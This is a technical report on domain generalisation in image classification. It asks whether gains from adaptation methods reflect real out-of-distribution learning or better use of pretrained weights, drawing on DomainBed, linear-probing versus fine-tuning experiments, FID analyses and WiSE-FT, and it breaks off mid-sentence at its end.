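# Whether gains from better use of pretrained weights are real out-of-distribution generalisation or only higher test scores

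## What is tested, and the two places a gain can come from

Domain generalisation is the part of machine learning that studies how to train a model on several kinds of data so that it also works on a kind absent from its training. Researchers call each kind a domain, meaning a set of data with a common origin or style, such as photographs, pencil sketches or the images from one wildlife camera. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an image classifier on pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Its error rate was 19.06% at the sites that had supplied training images and 41.04% at new sites, although all the sites were in the American Southwest and had much the same animals. Images from the new sites are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training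 data. Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on which training data is meant, and this distinction is important later in the report.

Classifiers of this sort usually start from pretrained weights, the parameters a network has after training on a large general dataset. An adaptation method then turns the pretrained network into a classifier for a specific task. When a new adaptation method scores higher on an unfamiliar domain, there are two possible explanations. The method may have learned something from the task data that carries over to that domain, or it may have made better use of what the network had already learned about the domain from pretraining.

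### The definition, and what is missing from it

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, give the definition in its usual form. There are $M$ source domains $S_1, \dots, S_M$. Each $S_j = \{(x_i^{(j)}, y_i^{(j)})\}_{i=1}^{n_j}$ is a set of $n_j$ labelled examples from a distribution $P_j(X,Y)$. One further domain, the target, follows a distribution $P_{te}$ that differs from all the others. The aim is a function $f$ with the smallest expected loss on the target:

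$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The learner can't minimise this expression directly because it gets no data from $P_{te}$, not even unlabelled images. (With unlabelled target images, the problem would be domain adaptation, which is easier.) Every method must therefore assume that something stays constant between the sources and the target, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out. Methods differ in what they assume stays constant.

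The definition does not mention pretraining, as Yu and colleagues themselves note. Two surveys word the restriction on training data differently. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) rules out access to the target "in training", while *Domain Generalization* (2021) requires the model to learn "using only source domain data", which, read literally, would forbid starting from pretrained weights. Researchers in the field use pretrained weights anyway, and the definitions don't specify whether an "unseen" domain must also be absent from the pretraining data.

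### Three datasets behind every score

A score in this field therefore depends on three datasets of very unequal size: the pretraining data, the source domains and the target domain. PACS, a standard benchmark, has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). When sketches are the target domain, the other three domains provide 6,062 source images. The image-text model CLIP was pretrained on about 400 million captioned images, roughly 66,000 times as many.

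Pretraining comes in three main kinds.

- **Supervised.** The network learns to predict a label for each image, most often on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its weights then carry information about the images and about the categories.
- **Self-supervised.** The network learns from images alone, typically by producing similar internal descriptions for two altered copies of one picture. MoCo and DINOv2 are examples.
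- **Image-text.** CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which training pushes to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and other pairs dissimilar ones. The captions come from the web and can mention anything, a drawing style as easily as an object.

Adaptation starts from the pretrained weights. The baseline is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It minimises the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ over the $n$ labelled images pooled from all source domains, without using their domain labels.

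A separate choice is which parameters to train. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as $f_{v,B}(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x)$. The feature extractor $g_B$, with parameters $B$, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer $v$ turns these features into a prediction. Linear probing (LP) keeps $B$ at its pretrained value $B_0$ and trains only $v$. Fine-tuning (FT) starts from $B_0$ and trains both.

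Kumar and colleagues observe that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. The starting weights matter so much because a large network can fit the source images in many ways, and these solutions give different predictions on images unlike the sources. The starting weights help determine which solution training reaches, so pretraining affects predictions on the target images, which are unlike the sources.

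A third option with CLIP is to use the model without adaptation. The text network encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the image is assigned to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. The accuracy of this procedure is called zero-shot accuracy. Because the procedure uses no source images, its accuracy measures what pretraining alone can do on the target.

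### The benchmarks

The usual test leaves one domain out. With PACS, researchers adapt the model on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. They start again with each of the other domains as the target, and the benchmark score is the average of the four results. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) call this a compromise forced by the small number of domains, since each trained model is tested on only one unfamiliar distribution.

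Six datasets of this type recur. The figures for NICO++ are for its public part; the whole has 80 classes and about 232,400 images.

| Dataset | Domains | What changes between them | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | style | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four photo collections: Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | how people collected the photos | 10,729 | 5 |
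| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product shots, everyday photos | style | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | four camera-trap sites, out of the original twenty | place, background, lighting | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photo, sketch | style | 586,575 | 345 |
| NICO++ | photos in six settings: autumn, rock, dim light, grass, outdoor, water | context | 88,866 | 60 |

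Work on CLIP often uses a different family of tests, in which ImageNet is the only source and the targets are other pictures of ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 is a new test set that its makers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-R shows objects as paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that its makers chose because a standard network misclassified them. ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, and only some of its classes are in ImageNet.

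ImageNet is the pretraining set for many PACS results and the source domain in the CLIP tests. A drawing in ImageNet-Sketch is OOD with respect to ImageNet, but it may not be OOD with respect to the web images used to pretrain CLIP.

Until 2020, scores from different papers were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks, data splits and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then built DomainBed, a common testbed. They ran ERM and eight specialised algorithms on the first five datasets in the table and two variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most of the specialised algorithms are designed to find what the source domains have in common. CORAL, for example, trains the network so that features from different domains have similar means and covariances. They tried 20 random draws of settings per target for each algorithm and ran the whole study three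 times, training 45,900 networks in total.

ERM averaged 67.0%, and the eight specialised algorithms fell between 65.5% and 67.2%. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best result in the earlier literature, and on OfficeHome 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that these improvements came from a bigger network, stronger data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes) and careful tuning, and they allowed that some rival methods might gain from the same treatment. The published version of 2021 covers fourteen algorithms, and again none beat ERM by more than one point. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tried to explain why ERM does so well. ERM remains the method to beat. For example, *FML-bench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents can improve on DomainBed's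 ERM.

However, the ERM in these comparisons was ordinary training applied to a pretrained model on every dataset except the two MNIST variants. The model was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ImageNet weights.

### Two routes to a higher score

Suppose we use two methods, A and B, to adapt the same pretrained weights to classify dogs, horses and guitars, training on the same photographs and paintings. When we test on sketches, method B scores five points higher than method A.

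Perhaps B learned from the source photographs and paintings to rely on outlines, because a dog's outline stays roughly the same in both while its colour and texture differ. This would help on sketches, which also have outlines, and it should help on other targets where outlines survive.

Alternatively, the pretraining data may have contained thousands of sketches of dogs, so the network could already recognise them before adaptation. Training on photographs and paintings removes some of this ability, but B loses less of it than A does. B then scores five points higher without having learned anything about sketches from the source domains. This can happen even when both methods start from the same pretrained weights, because they can differ in how much of those weights they preserve.

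The results in the paper that introduced PACS show signs of both routes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, adapted AlexNet, an older network, from ImageNet weights. With sketches as the target, training only the last layer gave 46.41% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 54.07%. With photographs as the target, the two were nearly level, at 86.79% and 87.70%. This suggests that ImageNet's features were almost sufficient for photographs, while training on the source images added useful features for sketches, though fine-tuning might also have made existing features easier to use. Li and colleagues drew a similar inference about a rival method, uDICA, which had the best score on photographs, 91.78%, but only 51.12% on sketches. They attributed its photograph score to its use of unaltered features already tuned to photographs.

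Three years later, in DomainBed, ERM reached 79.1% on the same sketches, a rise of 25 points with no new method for generalising across domains. The network, the augmentation and the tuning had all changed, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from better pretrained features. But the rise is far larger than any difference DomainBed found between algorithms on PACS.

CLIP makes the contribution of pretraining easier to see. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the six domains of DomainNet. The table compares those results with DomainBed's ERM, which was trained on the other five domains before being tested on each one.

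| DomainNet target | ERM from ImageNet weights (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | CLIP, zero-shot (Son and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 58.4 | 64.3 |
| Infographic | 19.2 | 41.6 |
| Painting | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Quick drawing | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Photo | 60.6 | 80.5 |
| Sketch | 49.7 | 57.9 |

The two models differ in network as well as pretraining, so this is not a controlled experiment. The results in the right-hand column involve no training on the source domains, yet they are higher on five of the six targets, in one case by more than 20 points. The exception is quick drawings, crude doodles on which both models do badly. An adaptation method that starts from CLIP and reaches 60% on sketches has to be judged against the 57.9% that CLIP scores without adaptation.

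Where pretraining cannot help, a gain can come only from the first route, which can be very hard. In Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's two digit datasets, the digits are red or blue, and colour is correlated with the label to a different degree in each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a small network here instead of the ImageNet one. When the target was the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed, ERM got 10.0% right. With settings chosen on held-back images from the source domains, none of the eight specialised algorithms did better than 10.5%. Choosing the settings by leaving out one source domain at a time raised the best of their scores to 22.8%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The dataset was designed to mislead models, so one should not read too much into these results, but they do show that a method designed to learn what domains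 share may fail to, even when there is something to learn.

The difficulty also arises in forecasting. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) compared pretrained models on data newer than the models, so none could have memorised the answers. The largest advantage went to one model's family, on the domain that made up most of that model's pretraining data.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, ask whether adaptation methods are getting better or whether rising scores only reflect stronger pretraining. Yu and colleagues suspect that the standard benchmarks reward the wrong thing. Part of the disagreement is empirical and concerns how much of a gain would remain if the pretrained weights held no information about the target. The rest is about what should count as OOD generalisation. A method that preserves CLIP's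 ability to recognise sketches is clearly useful to anyone who needs to classify sketches, but whether its gain is OOD generalisation depends on whether "distribution" refers to the source domains or to all the data used to train the weights.

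## The case that such gains are only higher test scores

Domain generalisation is meant to be tested on unseen data, and Yu and colleagues apply that requirement strictly. They call it leakage when information about the target domain reaches the model or its designer before the test, and they argue in four steps that ImageNet weights trained with labels are a source of leakage.

1. An evaluation should measure how well a model generalises from the source domains to the target, because researchers design the algorithms for that purpose.
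2. Supervised ImageNet weights carry information about ImageNet's images and category labels, and many target domains resemble ImageNet. All six benchmarks contain photographs, and three consist of nothing else.
3. On many targets, most of the accuracy comes from these weights and not from the source data.
4. Algorithms can differ in how well they use the weights. An algorithm that uses them well may therefore equal or beat one that generalises better from source to target.

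Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare algorithms from self-supervised or random starting weights. (They also recommend several target domains per model, to limit a separate kind of leakage that arises when people tune settings on the target.)

Supervised weights became standard mostly by habit. Researchers kept using them, as the first PACS baseline had, so that results stayed comparable, even as they moved from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then to ResNet-50. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows DomainBed's protocol for training, tuning and evaluation.

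### An invented pair of algorithms

Suppose that a pretrained network can already recognise a share $p$ of the target images. An algorithm called Retain preserves this ability on 95% of those images, and from the source data it learns to recognise 10% of the others. A rival called Transfer preserves the ability on only 80%, but learns to recognise 40% of the others. Their accuracies are

$$A_{\text{Retain}} = 0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p), \qquad A_{\text{Transfer}} = 0.80\,p + 0.40\,(1-p).$$

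On a target with $p = 0.8$, Retain scores 78% and Transfer 72%. On a target with $p = 0.2$, Retain scores 27% and Transfer 48%. Retain scores higher whenever $p$ is above two-thirds, although Transfer is four times as good at learning from the source data at every value of $p$.

So a misleading ranking is possible, but whether one occurs in practice depends on how large $p$ is on real benchmarks and on whether real algorithms differ in this way. The experiments below are about the size of $p$. They compare ways of training with ERM, so they cannot show that any particular algorithm leads because of pretraining.

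### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet weights separately by linear probing and by fine-tuning. They chose the settings for both methods on held-out source images. With enough training data, fine-tuning should do better, because it can adjust the features as well as the last layer. Where linear probing does as well or better, Yu and colleagues infer that the accuracy comes mostly from pretraining.

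| Target | LP | FT |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome, everyday photos | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| DomainNet, photos | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| PACS, photos | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| VLCS, average | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| NICO++, average | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| DomainNet, average | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| TerraIncognita, average | 37.6 | 48.1 |
| PACS, average | 67.3 | 85.3 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

The OfficeHome result is awkward for the field. Linear probing is the least ambitious adaptation method there is, and it beats fine-tuning by 2.4 points. Of the nine specialised algorithms whose OfficeHome scores Yu and colleagues list for these weights, only SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over the course of training, gains more than that over ERM. CORAL gains 2.2. (The ERM figure in that list is 66.5%, a point above Yu and colleagues' own fine-tuning run, and against it the probe's lead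 shrinks to 1.4 points.)

The pattern is less one-sided across all six datasets. Linear probing beats fine-tuning on 10 of the 28 targets, five of them by less than one point. Fine-tuning wins by more than 10 points on seven targets: the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, the clipart and sketches in DomainNet, and two of the camera-trap sites.

The PACS sketches are the clearest case of learning from source data. Fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons scores 31 points higher than a probe on the frozen features. The probe does no better than Li and colleagues' AlexNet probe did in 2017, so the newer network's frozen features are no more useful for sketches. Fine-tuning, however, has gained 23 points since then. Better pretraining may have made the features easier to adapt, but adapting them still required the source data.

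Adding a model with no pretraining is a more direct way to divide the credit. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on DomainNet, which allows a three-way comparison. The comparison is rough because the models trained from scratch had four source domains instead of five and trained for longer.

| DomainNet target | LP, frozen ImageNet features | Random start, source data only | FT, both |
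|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 61.9 | 42.9 | 59.0 |
| Painting | 41.8 | 37.2 | 45.9 |
| Infographic | 14.5 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Clipart | 42.1 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| Sketch | 31.9 | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Quick drawing | 3.4 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

On photographs, frozen ImageNet features beat a network trained only on the source data by 19 points, much as Yu and colleagues would expect. On clipart and sketches, the network trained only on the source data does better than the frozen features, and combining the two beats either alone. On quick drawings, the ImageNet weights appear to contribute nothing. The claim that accuracy comes mostly from pretraining therefore holds for photographs but not for several of the drawn domains, and a benchmark average combines results from both kinds of domain.

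Even a winning probe depends on source data, because its last layer is trained on source labels. When a probe trained on clipart, product shots and photos of chairs recognises a painted chair, the pretrained features make this possible, but the classifier was learned from the source domains and has transferred to the target.

### Freezing the network layer by layer

Yu and colleagues also tested steps between linear probing and fine-tuning. They treated ResNet-50 as four blocks of layers and froze the first one, two or three before training the rest. Accuracy on the target rose as they froze more blocks, which they took as a sign that relying more on pretraining and less on source data improves the score.

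The test covered four targets: the Pascal photographs in VLCS, the art images in OfficeHome, the everyday photos in OfficeHome, and the photographs in DomainNet. Linear probing had already beaten full fine-tuning on all four by about three to four points, so the direction of the trend was known in advance. The test also shows that the gain grows gradually as more layers are frozen, which makes it less likely to be an accident of training one layer alone. But freezing also leaves fewer parameters to fit to the source images, so the same curve would appear if fine-tuning overfitted those images. On PACS sketches, freezing more layers must at some point lower accuracy, since the fully frozen network scores 31 points below the fully trained one.

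### Distance from ImageNet

If the advantage of linear probing comes from leakage, it should be largest on targets that look most like ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers mostly use to judge generated images. One passes two sets of images through an Inception network, usually one trained on ImageNet, and records the features it computes. Each set then has a mean feature vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the distance is

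$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as these diverge. Yu and colleagues compared it with the relative gap $(\mathrm{Acc}_{LP} - \mathrm{Acc}_{FT})/\mathrm{Acc}_{FT}$, which is positive when linear probing is more accurate than fine-tuning.

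| Target | FID from ImageNet | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, everyday photos | 56.96 | +5.4% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62.22 | +4.7% |
| OfficeHome, product shots | 78.26 | +5.1% |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92.33 | −1.7% |
| PACS, photos | 103.75 | +0.4% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128.07 | −16.7% |
| PACS, cartoons | 148.52 | −33.1% |
| PACS, sketches | 209.68 | −40.5% |

The relation is strong, with a rank correlation of −0.95, but it is not monotone. Product shots and PACS photos both have a larger gap than the domain just above them in the table. Eight domains from two datasets are also a small sample. The large differences all come from the three non-photographic domains of PACS, which differ from photographs in many ways besides their distance from ImageNet.

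TerraIncognita fits less well. Its images are photographs, and Yu and colleagues name it among the datasets that resemble ImageNet, though they give no distances for it. Yet fine-tuning wins by 19.5 and 16.9 points at two of its four sites. Camera-trap photographs may be further from ImageNet than other photographs are, but if so, knowing that a dataset consists of photographs is a poor guide to leakage.

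If the Inception network used to measure distance learned its features from ImageNet, a large distance can also mean that those features describe drawings badly. The table would then show that linear probing does well where ImageNet features work well, which is almost true by definition and doesn't explain why those features work.

### What happens without the labels

Yu and colleagues then changed the starting weights, using a smaller network (ResNet-18) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). They also replaced supervised pretraining with self-supervised methods, namely versions of MoCo and SimCLR, both of which train a network to match altered copies of the same image. The averages on OfficeHome were as follows.

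| Network and pretraining | LP | FT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, supervised | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 11.8 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR-v2 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Linear probing does better on all three networks with supervised weights, but worse on both networks tested with self-supervised weights. Yu and colleagues infer that supervised weights leak more, because supervised training uses category labels as well as images.

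This fits poorly with the distance experiment. MoCo and SimCLR normally train on the same ImageNet photographs as the supervised network, so OfficeHome is equally far from the pretraining images in both cases. If resemblance between pretraining and target images were enough to make linear probing win, it should still win here. The difference is that MoCo and SimCLR train without category labels. Any leak must therefore consist of knowledge of categories, which FID does not measure.

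The results on other datasets also fit the leakage explanation less well than those on OfficeHome. With the supervised ViT-B/16, Yu and colleagues found that linear probing does worse than fine-tuning on every target in PACS and VLCS. On PACS photographs, which should be among the leakiest targets, linear probing gets 88.6% and fine-tuning 98.6%. On VLCS, linear probing trails by an average of 6.5 points with supervised weights but only 2.3 with MoCo-v3. By their criterion, the self-supervised transformer would be the leakier of the two.

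Some of the probes may have been bad. OfficeHome has 65 classes, so guessing would give about 1.5% accuracy, and the SimCLR-v2 probe reaches only 7.5%. Fine-tuning the same weights gives 53.8%, which would be surprising if the features held so little useful information. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) tested linear classifiers on frozen ResNet-50 features over eleven image datasets, and they averaged 72.6% with SimCLR, 75.1% with SimCLR-v2 and 73.8% with supervised weights. Those tests involved no shift between training and test data, so lower scores on OfficeHome are expected, but a fall from 75.1% to 7.5% is hard to explain by the shift alone when the supervised probe still gets 67.9%.

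The learning rate is a plausible cause. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) needed a learning rate of 30 to train a linear classifier on MoCo features. They took this unusually high value as a sign that these features can differ greatly in magnitude from supervised ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3.5}$ for ResNets in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues followed DomainBed's procedure but did not state the range for their probes.

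The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. But Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Even at the top of DomainBed's learning-rate range, a parameter would typically move by no more than about 1.6 over the 5,000 steps used for OfficeHome. If the features are small numbers, the last layer may need larger weights than that to separate 65 classes. A probe trained to convergence would settle the question.

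This explanation fits SimCLR best. MoCo-v3's probe reaches a respectable 61.0% on OfficeHome but is still seven points behind, so part of the difference between supervised and self-supervised weights is probably real.

### Good features without a leak

Linear probing may beat fine-tuning because the pretrained features are good and fine-tuning damages them, rather than because of leakage. Kumar and colleagues compared two generations of MoCo on Living-17, where the task is to sort animals into 17 groups and the target contains different species or breeds from the source (for instance, brown and polar bears after training on black and sloth bears). With MoCo-v2 features, linear probing scored 82.2% on the target and fine-tuning scored 77.8%. With a MoCo-v1 network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, linear probing scored 66% and fine-tuning scored 71%.

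So linear probing can outperform fine-tuning with self-supervised weights, at least when the probe is well fitted, as it was by Kumar and colleagues, who used regularised logistic regression. Living-17 is made from ImageNet images, so the target was not absent from pretraining. But this was true for both versions of MoCo, and linear probing had the advantage with only one of them. Exposure to the target images was therefore not enough to give linear probing the advantage, and the quality of the features made the difference.

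Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that one set of features is useful for both source and target, and that pretraining has come close to finding it. They suggest that this can happen when the pretraining data covers both distributions, which is close to what Yu and colleagues mean by leakage. But Kumar and colleagues present this as only one way it can happen. Features for edges, shapes and parts could be useful in a new domain whether or not pretraining included it.

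Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*, give a simple model of how this could work. Each image has a dominant feature, which predicts the label equally well in source and target, and a "silent" feature, which predicts it only weakly in the source. Training on the source tends to suppress the silent feature. Let $a$ and $b$ be the squared strengths of the dominant and silent features in the source, $\sigma$ the noise in each, and $\gamma$ the factor by which the silent feature's link to the label changes in the target. If adaptation keeps both features intact, the error on the target is

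$$R = F\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{a + \gamma b}{\sqrt{a + b}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so a larger fraction means a smaller error. Dropping the silent feature gives $F(-\sqrt{a}/\sigma)$. Comparing the two expressions shows that keeping it always helps when $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$, that is, when the feature remains at least half as informative in the target as in the source. Nothing in the model requires that pretraining included the target. It does show the risk of preservation, though: if $\gamma$ is negative, the feature misleads and the model is better off without it.

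Zhao and colleagues also tested self-supervised weights from SwAV, a method that combines image matching with clustering. With these weights, plain ERM averaged 62.8% over the five main DomainBed datasets, against 64.0% with supervised weights, and most of the deficit was on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They then trained the last layer before the rest of the network and averaged parameters over training, both to preserve pretrained features, and reported state-of-the-art results on benchmarks with large shifts. This is a problem for Yu and colleagues' remedy because, although self-supervised weights may carry less information about the target's categories, an algorithm like Retain can still gain by preserving what they carry.

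Yu and colleagues call designing algorithms that make better use of pretrained weights an "interesting and meaningful research direction of valuable practical usage". They recommend the strongest pretrained weights available to anyone who simply wants the highest accuracy on a new domain. They would restrict the choice of weights only when the purpose is to compare how well algorithms generalise from source domains to a target.

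## The case that preserving pretrained features is real robustness

Someone who needs a classifier for a new wildlife camera cares whether it labels the new photographs correctly, not which dataset it learned from. Researchers who design methods to preserve pretrained features share this view. They add that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model worse on unfamiliar images than it was before, so a method that prevents this loss improves the model people will use. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) ask whether a model like CLIP can be fine-tuned without lowering its accuracy under distribution shift. They avoid the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" because CLIP, when used without adaptation, has not been trained on the source distribution either.

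In *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) suspect that source and target domains often differ too much for any method to learn from the sources alone what stays constant across both. Their solution, which Yu and colleagues would call leakage, is to use pretrained models for "general representations across various domains including unseen target domains".

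The most radical way to preserve pretrained features is to skip fine-tuning. In *Domain Generalization using Pretrained Models without Fine-tuning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) froze 15 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a linear layer to translate ImageNet's classes into those of the task, and a small network to decide how much weight each frozen model gets on each image. They reported better results than the best earlier methods, with about 99% fewer trained parameters. No single model was best on all four camera-trap sites of TerraIncognita, so the source data were still useful for learning which model to trust on which image.

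### How fine-tuning damages good features

Kumar and colleagues explain the damage with a model of two linear layers, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$, in which the feature extractor is simply a matrix $B$ and $v$ is again the last layer, or head. Let the rows of $X$ be the source inputs and $Y$ their labels. Fine-tuning lowers the squared error $\lVert XB^{\top}v - Y\rVert^2$ by following two gradients:

$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X, \qquad \nabla_v = 2\,BX^{\top}(XB^{\top}v - Y).$$

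The first expression ends in $X$, so every update to $B$ is a weighted sum of source inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the source inputs, then $Xu = 0$, and $Bu$ keeps its pretrained value however long training lasts. Training therefore changes features only in the directions that the source data covers. But all inputs share one head, which training fits to the changed features. On a target image, the model applies this head to features that have not changed with it.

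Suppose, for example, that the true rule is $y = 15x_1 + 15x_2$ and the pretrained features are perfect up to scale, $B_0 = (4, 4)$. The source data varies only in $x_1$. Linear probing keeps $B_0$ fixed and finds $v = 3.75$, which gives the correct coefficient on both inputs. Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and updates $v$ and the first entry of $B$ together. With very small steps, the difference between their squares stays at its starting value, $4^2 - 0^2 = 16$. Training stops when their product is 15, which happens at $v = 3$ and $B = (5, 4)$. The model then computes $15x_1 + 12x_2$, which fits the source data perfectly, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is 20% too low because $x_2$ did not vary in training.

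Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for data with more dimensions than the source inputs span. If $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the error on the target, then at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The important quantities are $\varphi$, which measures how far the head starts from the correct one, and $\epsilon$, which measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal. Among the other terms, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest spread of the target inputs in any direction, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the source, $k$ is the number of features, and $w_\star$ is the true rule. With perfect features, linear probing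 has no error on the target, while fine-tuning has some error at every step, so stopping early does not remove it. With imperfect features, fine-tuning does better on the source distribution because it can correct the features.

The role of $\varphi$ suggests that starting with a good head would help. To get one, we can train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the small example, the probe already fits the source data, so both gradients are zero and fine-tuning leaves the perfect features unchanged.

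Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts, including satellite images from other continents, new breeds of animal, and four alternative ImageNet test sets.

| Test data | FT | LP | LP, then FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, average of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shift, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
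| CIFAR-10 to STL (everyday objects) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (a close replica) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

The averages fit the theory, but they depend heavily on three datasets. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for almost nine-tenths of linear probing's net lead under shift, and its lead on the other seven datasets averages little more than one point. On DomainNet, linear probing also won by 4.9 points without shift, which Kumar and colleagues think may reflect the small training set of about 20,000 images. Ordinary overfitting by the fine-tuned network therefore probably explains some of linear probing's 24-point lead under shift on DomainNet.

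The combined method gives stronger evidence of real robustness. It had the best average both with and without the shift, and under the shift it beat the plain probe on frozen features by 2.7 points. Retaining pretrained knowledge would not by itself explain that gain, so the method must also have learned something from the source data that carried over.

Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using target data, which no real user could do, fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each image in Living-17, the animal dataset. The average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. Source features moved further, as predicted, but the gap was small, whereas in the linear model features in unseen directions do not move at all. When fine-tuning started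 from a trained linear probe, both distances were less than a tenth as large. This suggests that starting with a good head works mainly because it keeps the whole network close to where it began.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

If closeness is what helps, one can impose it directly. Wortsman and colleagues do so after training, with a method called WiSE-FT. Let $\theta_0$ be CLIP's parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ its parameters afterwards. The final model uses a weighted average of the two:

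$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

When fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. This isn't guaranteed for a whole network, and averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging works here because $\theta_1$ was fine-tuned from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the target. With ImageNet as the source, the averaged models under shift beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points and unadapted CLIP by 1 to 9 points. On six other shifts, they beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 points (on a replica of CIFAR-10) to 23.2 points (on a video dataset), and lost at most 0.3 points on the source distribution.

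A more recent comparison shows where such gains come from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, tested WiSE-FT beside their own method, which resumes training after fine-tuning has finished. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

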